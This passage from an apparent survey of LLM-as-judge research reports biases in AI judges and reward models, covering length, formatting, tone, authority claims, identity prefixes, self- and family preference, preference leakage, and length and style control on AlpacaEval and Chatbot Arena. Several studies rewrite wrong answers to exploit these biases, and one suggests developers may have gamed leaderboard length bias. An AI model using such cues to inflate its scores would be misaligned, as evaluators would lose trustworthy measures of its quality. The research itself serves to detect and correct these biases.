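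Heavier edits can have a large effect. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a language model lengthen the worse response in pairs from RewardBench to roughly twice its original length. The error rate of a Llama judge rose from 24.9% to 58.5%, and that of a Mistral judge from 34.7% to 65.7%. The two studies are hard to compare, because a tiny difference in score can reverse a choice between two close responses. A rewrite that doubles a response's length may also add useful information.

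Zarei and colleagues removed most of the difference in length between summaries. When the models' original summaries were compared, the longer one won 74% of the time, and winners were on average 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The researchers then had the models revise each summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. After that, the longer one won 57% of the time, and the average difference fell to about one word. Without human verdicts, the study cannot show how many of the longer summaries' original wins were mistakes, since a longer summary can include more of the article's important facts.

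Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias is now small, because the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, they did not edit the responses. A judge could reward length and still show no correlation if the longer responses in the test set tended to be worse in other ways.

### Formatting

Many tests of formatting also change the wording or content of the answer. For example, a 2024 dataset by Chen and colleagues contains answers that GPT-4 rewrote with headings, bold text and emojis. *VoirDire* (2026), which reuses the dataset, warns that the rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answer, so a higher score may not be due to the formatting.

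Lai and colleagues report a modest effect for one judge, Qwen3 8B. When a language model rewrote the wrong answers to exploit a bias towards formatting, the judge's error rate on questions with a definite answer rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. Rewrites meant to exploit a length bias raised it from 36.7% to 43.5%. The language model may also have changed the wording, so a program that added or removed only the formatting marks would better isolate the effect of formatting.

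*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested five judges of edited pictures, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with visual changes that left the quality of the edit intact. Changing the colour saturation never moved ratings beyond the judges' ordinary variation. Adding a sticker that covered at most 4% of the picture had a larger effect and tended to count against the picture in comparisons.

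### Tone and authority

Emotional language had the strongest effect on the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The general-purpose models of 2026 were less biased overall. Most questions in this test were about mathematics and science, where many readers would also find an angry or fearful answer worse, so not every changed verdict is clearly a mistake.

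Confidence is hard to test separately from content because it is partly content. "This is certainly true" makes a stronger claim than "this is probably true", and a good judge should mark down certainty that the evidence doesn't support. Xu and colleagues tested a related change in tone by adding a few neutral, scholarly terms to answers. Llama 3.1 8B's scores rose by about 0.17 points on average, ranging from 0.02 on school mathematics to 0.34 on questions that invite common misconceptions.

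They also added plausible academic citations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect averaged close to zero but ranged from a gain of 0.21 points on medical questions to a loss of 0.16 on puzzles about social situations. A note claiming that the response had been carefully revised and professionally refined had a larger effect, raising scores by 0.78 points.

A note that most reviewers had found the response unhelpful lowered the score Llama 3.1 8B gave it by 1.56 points, but a note that most had found it helpful also lowered the score, by 0.46 points. Unfavourable edits as a whole lowered the scores given by all seven judges in the study, with average drops ranging from 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3 14B).

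Appeals to authority can be more effective when they concern the verdict itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), AI agents judged items after reading a claim that someone had already found a particular problem in them. The claim had the largest effect when it was attributed to a named human expert and the smallest when it was attributed to another LLM judge. One agent, Qwen3-235B, abandoned 77% of its correct verdicts on one dataset, though the sample was small (36 of 47). This harmful flip rate counts only items that the judge got right without the claim, so overall accuracy can change less than the rate suggests. The accuracy of the judge that did best under the claim fell from 74.7% to 66.8%.

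### BiasScope: searching for unknown biases

All of these experiments start with a cue that someone thought of. Lai and colleagues built BiasScope to find others automatically. It needs a judge to test and a stronger "teacher" model, in most of their experiments Qwen2.5-72B, and works in four steps:

1. The teacher rewrites the worse response in each RewardBench pair to exploit a bias from a list. The list begins with seven known biases, including length, authority and emotional tone.
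2. The judge compares the pairs and explains its choices. When it chooses wrongly, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth.
3. The teacher reads these explanations and names the biases they suggest. It merges similar ones and drops any already on the list.
4. For each remaining bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs with one correct and one subtly incorrect answer. If the judge's error rate goes up, the bias joins the list, and the cycle starts again.

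After up to four cycles, BiasScope found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, including preferences for novelty, elaborate explanations and answers that seem educational. The rewrites raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 points on average, and by 11.1 points in mathematics.

The number of biases is less meaningful than the increase in errors, because any increase, however small, puts a bias on the list. "Moral licensing" made Qwen3 8B's list after the model's error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. Many entries also overlap, such as elaboration bias, explanation bias and information bias. The comparison is with the untouched answers, not with neutral rewrites, so part of the effect could come from the teacher's general polish instead of the named cue.

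Lai and colleagues checked whether the rewrites had accidentally corrected the wrong answers. They used another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to compare the final answers in each pair, and it marked 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten pairs as matching. That increase is too small to explain most of the extra errors. JudgeBench also suits this test because an answer that is still wrong should lose however well it reads.

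A second check concerned length. The researchers cut the rewritten RewardBench responses back to about the length of the originals:

| Version of the worse response | Llama error rate | Average tokens | Mistral error rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 183 | 34.7% | 210 |
| Rewritten to exploit various biases | 46.4% | 241 | 54.7% | 276 |
| The same, cut short | 27.9% | 170 | 36.1% | 196 |

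They argue that length can't be the whole explanation, since the error rates stayed slightly above those for the originals. But truncating the responses reduced the increase from about 21 points to about 2. The test is also unfair to the rewrites, because a response that stops halfway is worse than a complete one, so it doesn't establish how much of the effect comes from length.

JudgeBench-Pro is a harder benchmark built from JudgeBench. The teacher made ten biased versions of each JudgeBench pair, and the researchers kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both orders. Human annotators then checked whether bias had caused the errors and removed 163 pairs whose two answers were equivalent. At least two people confirmed each pair, with high agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect). GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on JudgeBench to 74.7% on JudgeBench-Pro. The error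 rate of Doubao-Seed-1.6, the most robust of the five models tested, rose from 11.9% to 20.4%.

Some of that increase is due to selection rather than the biases, because keeping only pairs that one strong judge got wrong also favors questions that were hard to begin with. Comparing these pairs with their original versions would separate the two effects.

### Opening phrases and reward models

Even the first sentence of a response may affect a reward model's score. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of responses. They trained models on public preference data, including questions and answers from Reddit. The models took both responses together as input and scored the two possible orders.

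One measure, auto-influence, compares two copies of the same response with different prefixes, *p₁* and *p₂*. The win rate is the share of copies with *p₁* that beat the copy with *p₂*, and

winrate deviation = win rate − 0.5

The other measure, cross-influence, uses two different responses, with *p₁* on the better one and *p₂* on the worse one:

accuracy deviation = accuracy with the prefixes − accuracy without them

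For a Llama 2 7B model trained on legal advice from Reddit, a response beginning "I am a woman." beat an identical one with no prefix 98.8% of the time. It beat "I am a man." 90.5% of the time. The effect on the model's accuracy, 79% without prefixes, was much smaller:

| Prefix on the better response | Prefix on the worse response | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I am a woman." | −18.0 |
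| "I am a woman." | None | +9.0 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | −0.1 |
| None | "I am black." | −15.2 |

The two measures differ because when the responses are identical, the model can only choose by the prefix, so even a slight preference can produce a win rate near 100%. When the responses differ, the prefix has to outweigh the difference between them. It sometimes did, as on questions about human resources, where starting the better answer with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman." reduced accuracy to 47%, below chance.

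The preference seems to come mainly from the training data. The base models preferred different prefixes before training, but after training on Reddit data they all tended to favour "I am a woman." and "I am black." With Anthropic's HH data, in which a machine wrote the responses, models preferred no prefix at all. The Reddit preference may arise because popular comments there often begin with something about the writer, such as a relevant job, although this would not explain why models favour one identity over another. Kumar and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2 generation and earlier, so their figures may not apply to current reward models.

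### Objections to the method

An edit meant to change only a cue can also change quality. Padding makes a text slower to read, a citation may look like evidence, and a note that most reviewers disliked a response is arguably relevant information. Swapping the order of the answers avoids this problem completely. For other cues, researchers can use answers that are right or wrong regardless of style, as in JudgeBench, or choose an edit that can only make the text worse, such as repeating sentences.

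Human raters can check whether an edit that rewrites the prose also changes its quality. Xu and colleagues did this for their changes to length and tone, and report that the edits preserved the quality people saw in the answers. The check needs many ratings if the effect is small. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliably detecting a difference of 0.16 points would take about 1,400 ratings of each version, or fewer if the same people rated both. A smaller check could still rule out a change in quality large enough to explain the biggest effects.

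Artificial edits may also be cruder or rarer than the variation in real responses. Few people or chatbots begin legal advice with "I am a woman", and Kumar and colleagues present their prefixes as a diagnostic tool, not as typical input. Rare cues can still matter when developers train a model against the evaluator, because training can make a rare feature common if it raises the score. Results from one kind of judging may also not apply to another. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* reports that a cue's effect depends on whether the judge gives a score or compares two candidates.

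A high flip rate does not show how much of a judge's benchmark score depends on the cue. That also depends on how often the cue appears and which response has it:

change in accuracy = d × [s × g − (1 − s) × h]

Here *d* is the share of benchmark pairs in which only one response has the cue, and *s* is the share of those pairs in which that response is the better one. The cue changes a share *g* of verdicts from wrong to right when it is on the better response, and a share *h* from right to wrong when it is on the worse one.

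Suppose adding a citation to a response flips 15% of verdicts in its favor, whether the response is the better or the worse of the pair. Suppose also that when only one response has a citation, it is the better one 70% of the time. If such pairs make up 10% of the total, the cue adds 0.6 percentage points to the judge's accuracy. Length differs in almost every pair, so at the same rates it would add about 6 points. A cue that was equally common on better and worse responses would add nothing.

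Researchers can estimate *g* and *h* by putting the cue on each response in turn, and can count *d* and *s* in the benchmark itself. The estimate will be off if the edits are stronger than natural differences, or if the test pairs are closer in quality than the benchmark's. Lukassen and colleagues found that most of their edits mainly flipped verdicts that the typed decision models had been unsure about. A more direct method is to remove the cue from the benchmark's own responses and score the judge again. Zarei and colleagues did this for length, but they had no human verdicts, so they could measure the change in the judges' preferences but not in their accuracy.

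## Judges that favour particular systems

A judge's preference for particular systems is harder to test than a preference for length or position. Researchers can lengthen a response or move it within the prompt, but they cannot change which system wrote it without changing the text.

A prompt can reveal the writer to a judge in two ways. It may contain a label, such as the system names that Random-sysname uses. More often it hides the name, but the style of the text reveals the writer. On EmoPrefer-V2, for example, a word-based classifier almost always identified the writer.

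Favouring strong systems can raise a judge's agreement with the reference verdicts because strong systems usually win. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to questions from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, using the majority verdict of three other language models as the reference. QwQ-32B beat Llama 3.1 70B on 92.4% of the questions. An evaluator that always chose the stronger model would have matched the reference on that same share without reading either answer, but would have been wrong every time Llama's answer was better. For the closely matched Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, it would have matched the reference on only 54.5% of the questions.

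When a judge favours its own answers, the effect on its measured accuracy depends on how often those answers are better. Suppose an impartial judge identifies the better answer 75% of the time, and self-preference changes this to 90% when the judge's own answer is better and 50% when it is worse. Accuracy then rises to 82% if the judge's answer is better in 80% of the test pairs, but falls to 62% if it is better in only 30%. Self-preference would therefore raise a strong model's score on an ordinary meta-evaluation and lower a weak model's.

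### Labels that describe the author

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested labels on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. People had written all the texts. The prompt attributed each text to a human, a human expert, a large language model (LLM) or an unknown source. In separate runs, it gave each text a date instead, either 1950 or 2025.

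The two texts in each pair had different labels, which the researchers then swapped. The table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when it had the row's first label than when it had the second.

| Labels | Texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, unknown | ELI5 | 18 | Not tested |
| Human, unknown | ELI5 | 7 | 3 |
| Human, unknown | LitBench | 14 | 6 |
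| Human, LLM | ELI5 | 4 | 6 |
| Human, LLM | LitBench | 16 | 22 |
| LLM, unknown | ELI5 | 4 | 5 |
| LLM, unknown | LitBench | 4 | 5 |
| 2025, 1950 | ELI5 | 30 | 16 |
| 2025, 1950 | LitBench | 16 | 4 |

These are net changes, so the number of individual verdicts that flipped may be higher. With 100 pairs, the shifts of 22 and 30 points are too large to be due to chance in which pairs the researchers chose, but those of 3 to 7 points might be.

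The judges also had to give a brief reason for each verdict. None of the reasons mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, so a developer reading them would not have discovered the effect.

The labels described kinds of author, not particular systems, and real names may work differently. *UDA* (2025) mentions earlier evidence that showing real names reduces self-preference in large models and increases it in small ones. Developers can prevent both effects by leaving labels out of the prompt, but the judge can still see the style of each answer.

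### Recognising one's own text

In the best-known early study of self-recognition, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models judge summaries of news articles. They found a linear correlation between how well a model recognised its own text and how strongly it preferred that text, as Chen, Wei and colleagues recount in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025).

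A judge may prefer its own text because it recognises it, but Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) argue in *Play Favorites* that researchers who compare a judge's scores for its own text with its scores for other models' text can mistake real quality for bias. If a model writes better summaries than other models, a fair judge should prefer them, even if the judge is that same model.

### When a judge is right to prefer its own answer

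Questions with checkable answers let researchers separate justified from unjustified self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues had 11 models answer questions in mathematics (MATH500), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (MBPP+). Each model then judged its own answers against those of a fixed set of seven other models.

Models that answered more questions correctly preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three tests. They were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. On MATH500, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time.

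Yet Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was the wrong one. Together, the two figures imply that its answer was wrong in only about 4% of the pairs with one correct answer, so always choosing its own answer would have been right about 96% of the time. High accuracy on such pairs is therefore poor evidence that a judge checked the mathematics.

Even the 86% does not prove favouritism. A model that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognise the correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

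excess = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses another model's inferior answer)

In both cases, the alternative is the same better answer. The table gives some of the results. These are the judge's average probabilities of choosing an answer, so they are not directly comparable with the 86%.

| Judge | Test | Chooses its own inferior answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
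| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | XSum news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, though about half of the individual experiments still showed a significant excess. Roytburg and colleagues reran the 2024 summary experiments, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better, and the excess disappeared. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's.

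The control is imperfect. If the other model belongs to the judge's family, subtracting its result may remove real favouritism. On the other hand, two inferior answers may not be equally convincing, and a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Roytburg and colleagues got similar but less certain results when they used only control answers that made the same mistake as the judge's answer. Some samples were also small. The result for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500 comes from 20 problems.

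Studies disagree about how model size affects a judge's bias toward its own answers, partly because they measure that bias differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues took the share of pairs in which a judge picks its own answer and subtracted the share in which the reference judgments favour that answer. They found the most bias in small models, with a gap of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B compared with 2.1 for the 14B version. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to choose their own answers when those answers were wrong.

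Random voting can account for much of the small models' bias. A judge that votes at random picks its own answer in half of all pairs, so if its answer is better in only 10% of them, it appears to have a bias of 40 percentage points. Qwen2.5 0.5B's results fit this explanation, since it chose its own inferior answers about half the time and other models' inferior answers just as often. Larger models choose inferior answers less often overall, but several of them do so more often when the inferior answer is their own.

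To test the role of style, Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style. The measured bias of the Llama 3.1 8B base model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This suggests that style contributes to the bias, although the measured bias would also fall if rewriting made the two answers closer in quality and the judge was partly guessing.

### Newer judges and human ratings

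Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges did not choose between answers but decided whether each answer met a specific requirement, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. A program could check every decision. The measure of bias is a ratio:

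ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes

On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its own failures at 1.8 times the rate at which it passed unrelated models' failures. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its decisions correct. Even if it passed all of its own failures, a ratio of 20.2 means that it passed at most 5% of the unrelated models' failures. When that rate is so low, a few errors can produce a large ratio.

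The problems GPT-5 failed were also probably harder, which makes a judge more likely to miss a mistake. The ratio does not correct for this, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remained when they controlled for difficulty. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two significantly.

Self-preference can still matter in practice. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, it changed models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did.

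Where no program can check the answers, human ratings can take its place. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had trained annotators rate 5,364 responses by nine models on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The same models also rated the responses. A regression then separated the judge's preferences from quality:

judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the response is its own) + λ (if a model from its family wrote it)

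The full equation also allows for differences between the qualities rated. The self-preference term, γ, was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models and negative for Llama 3 8B. The effects were small, but most average scores were between 0.9 and 1, so the differences between models were small too. A gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the bias.

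Noise in the human ratings could inflate γ. It makes a regression correct too little for quality, so a model that writes better responses than its rivals can appear biased towards itself. However, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges from other model families.

### Preference for the same family

In the regression, GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did find such a preference in Llama, using a design that needs no quality score for each response. Judges from four families compared responses from the same four families. Every judge saw every pair in both orders, and none saw its own responses.

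The simplest calculation compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, but this mixes bias with quality. Awuni and colleagues write the average support that judge family *j* gives to candidate family *c* as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is the candidate's general strength and γ_jc is the extra support from that particular judge. For a family *f*, comparing its judge's support for *f* and for the other three families gives 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff). Comparing the support that *f* gets from its own judge and from the other three judges gives 4/3 × γ_ff, without the strength term.

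| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Difference | Simple calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

(The differences are in percentage points, from unrounded figures where available.)

The simple calculation makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi impartial, mainly because Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the calculation accounts for response strength, the two have the same bias, and the bias averages 6.7 points across the four families.

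A judge might still favour systems from its own family because it detects real merits that other judges miss. To test this, Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to a regression on 248 pairs. The same-family effect hardly changed, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. This evidence is useful but limited, because the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

The 6.7-point figure may understate the preference. In 55% of cases, swapping the order of the responses changed the winner, and these cases counted as ties. Among verdicts that stayed the same after the swap, the effect was 21 points, although some judges contributed more of these verdicts than others.

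Familiar wording may explain part of the preference. On average, judges assigned tokens (words or parts of words) in their own family's responses about twice the probability they assigned tokens in other families' responses. Including this probability in the regression reduced the same-family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not conclude that familiarity causes the preference, since predictable text may also be better. If familiarity does cause it, a judge can favour its own family's responses without identifying which model wrote them.

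Judges of images show a similar pattern. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that every model tested favoured its own outputs to some degree, and that nine of 12 combinations of Qwen-based models showed a preference for related models.

### Preferences inherited through training

Developers usually build reward models from language models that can write answers. In an appendix to *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model favours text written by the model it was built from. They had reward models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen score eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Because reward models use different scales, they converted the scores for each prompt to ranks.

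Reward models built on the same base model ranked responses from that model, or from a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did. All the reward models ranked the same responses, so differences in quality cannot explain this. The preference remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. The training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes responses by Tulu, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on another dataset did.

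A judge can even favour an otherwise unrelated model that learned from its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

The preference leakage score compares how often a student model wins when its own teacher is the judge with how often it wins when the rival student's teacher is the judge. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%. A quality difference between the students would not produce a positive score by itself, because it would affect both judges' verdicts in the same direction.

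| Teachers, also the judges | Student model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | Mistral 7B | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | Qwen2.5 14B | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama and Gemini | Qwen2.5 14B | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | Mistral 7B | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The scores for GPT-4o and Llama are close to zero, possibly because these two models, and therefore their students, write in similar styles. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the effect grew with the share of the training data that came from the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues also report that judges had difficulty recognising their students' text, which is further evidence that a judge can favour text without explicitly recognising it.

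This bias is hard to avoid. A developer can exclude a judge's own family from a comparison, but may not know which other models were trained on the judge's outputs, because companies often do not disclose which models generated their training data.

### Scoring a judge that knows only the authors

Self-preference experiments measure how a verdict depends on the judge, not how much of a judge's benchmark score comes from favouring systems that usually win. A judge with no bias towards its own model family could still get much of its score by recognising strong models.

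An author-only baseline would measure how well a judge could score by knowing only which model wrote each response. Researchers would replace each response with its model's name, ask the judge to choose, and compare its choices with the benchmark's labels. They could also skip the judge and always choose the model with the higher win rate on separate data. The regression on EmoPrefer-V2 was a test of this kind, and it came close to matching a trained judge using only the models' names.

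The score from always choosing the stronger model would depend heavily on which models the benchmark compares. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, where the four model families were closely matched and reversed verdicts counted as ties, always choosing the stronger family would have matched the panel's verdicts only about 55% of the time, counting each tie as half a match. The same strategy could score more than 90% on a benchmark that mostly paired models as unequal as QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

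## Length and style on public leaderboards

Some models tend to write longer and more heavily formatted answers than others. If a judge rewards length and formatting, these models can rise on a leaderboard without giving more useful answers. Experiments with edited responses show that length can sway a judge, but not how much it has affected real rankings. Public leaderboards provide evidence of its effect on rankings because they record thousands of verdicts on dozens of models.

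### AlpacaEval's win rate

AlpacaEval was a popular automatic leaderboard for chatbots in 2023 and 2024. It tests each model on 805 fixed instructions. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the model's answer is better. The win rate is the average:

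win rate = 100 × average of P(judge prefers the model's answer)

The designers randomised the order but did nothing about length, because people had shown similar preferences in the data they analysed. To measure how much length mattered, Dubois and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking each model either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table shows the win rates before and after correcting for length.

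| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Verbose | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

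Asking for detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 64%, and asking for brevity lowered it to 23%. Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 were level under the standard prompt, but Claude moved almost 9 points ahead when only it was asked for detail. Verbosity helped Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, very little, so it could not make up for a large difference in quality.

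### Removing length from the win rate

The correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

P(model's answer preferred) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

The logistic function is the one in the Bradley-Terry model.

- The model term, θₘ − θ_b, is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- The length term depends on Δ, the difference in length between the two answers, divided by *s*, the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less once an answer is already much longer. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects this model's results.
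- In the instruction term, γₓ measures how difficult instruction *x* is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b allows that difficulty to affect the two models differently.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the instruction difficulties once, using all the models together. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change the existing scores. To compute a model's score, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. The result estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

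Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4 and a φ of 1.2, and the test has only two instructions. On the first, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is 1.2 × tanh(1), or 0.91. On the second, the answers are equally long.

| Instruction | Model term | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win | Without length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 65% | 43% |
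| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | | | 49% | 38% |

The model seems almost equal to the baseline, but its length-controlled win rate is only 38%.

On the real leaderboard, the correction made scores much less sensitive to the prompt, cutting the standard deviation across the three prompts from 25% of the average score to 10%. GPT-4 Turbo still lost 8 points when asked to be concise, perhaps because its shorter answers were less complete. Verbose Claude 2.1 still matched standard GPT-4.

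The correction also changed the rankings. In March 2024, the baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters, while those of the June 2023 GPT-4 averaged 1,140. After the correction, that GPT-4 rose 20 places, and its win rate increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral-based model from Snorkel, which used a reward model to choose the best of 16 answers, averaged 2,616 characters. It fell eight places, and its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus overtook it, rising from 29.0% to 40.4%.

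Dubois and colleagues note large falls among open models trained with RLHF, which could mean that developers exploited AlpacaEval's bias towards long answers. However, reward models often give long answers higher scores too, so training with one could have made answers longer even if no developer was aiming for a high AlpacaEval ranking.

### The correlation with Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Over the 38 models that appeared on both, length control raised the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This statistic compares ranks. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, then

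ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

For 38 models, the increase means the typical (root-mean-square) difference in rank fell from 3.8 places to 2.2. A bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not conclusive. Two simpler corrections for length reached correlations of 0.95 and 0.96.

Chatbot Arena voters also favoured longer answers, and its ranking did not yet correct for this. If correcting for length brought AlpacaEval closer to that ranking, AlpacaEval's automatic judge had probably been giving length more weight than the voters did.

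Even a correlation of 0.98 is weak evidence that a judge's individual verdicts are right. The uncorrected leaderboard had a correlation of 0.94, even though one sentence in the prompt could move a model's score by 14 points or more. Win rates on the leaderboard ranged from about 2% to 50%, and an evaluator can put such unequal models in roughly the right order while getting many individual verdicts wrong.

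Averaging also hides errors. If a judge prefers the better model's answer on only 55% of instructions and its errors are independent, it will still rank the better model higher over 805 instructions 99.8% of the time. The system-only evaluator from the earlier example would have a perfect correlation. Testing individual judgements requires labels for individual pairs of answers, preferably pairs in which the cues do not favour the better answer.

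### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, lets anyone enter a prompt and compare answers from two unnamed language models. The site reveals the names after the user votes. It ranks the language models with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength, β, that best explains its wins and losses.

In August 2024 the group that then ran the site introduced style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds four differences between the answers to the regression:

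P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four features are an answer's length in tokens and its counts of Markdown lists, headers and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalises the results so that their coefficients are comparable.

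| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

With a length coefficient of 0.249, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would win 56% of votes against it. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, uses the usual rating scale, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of winning. On that scale, the length advantage is worth about 43 points.

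The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression also included length. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression without length attributes part of length's effect to lists.

The adjustment changed many ranks, including these:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
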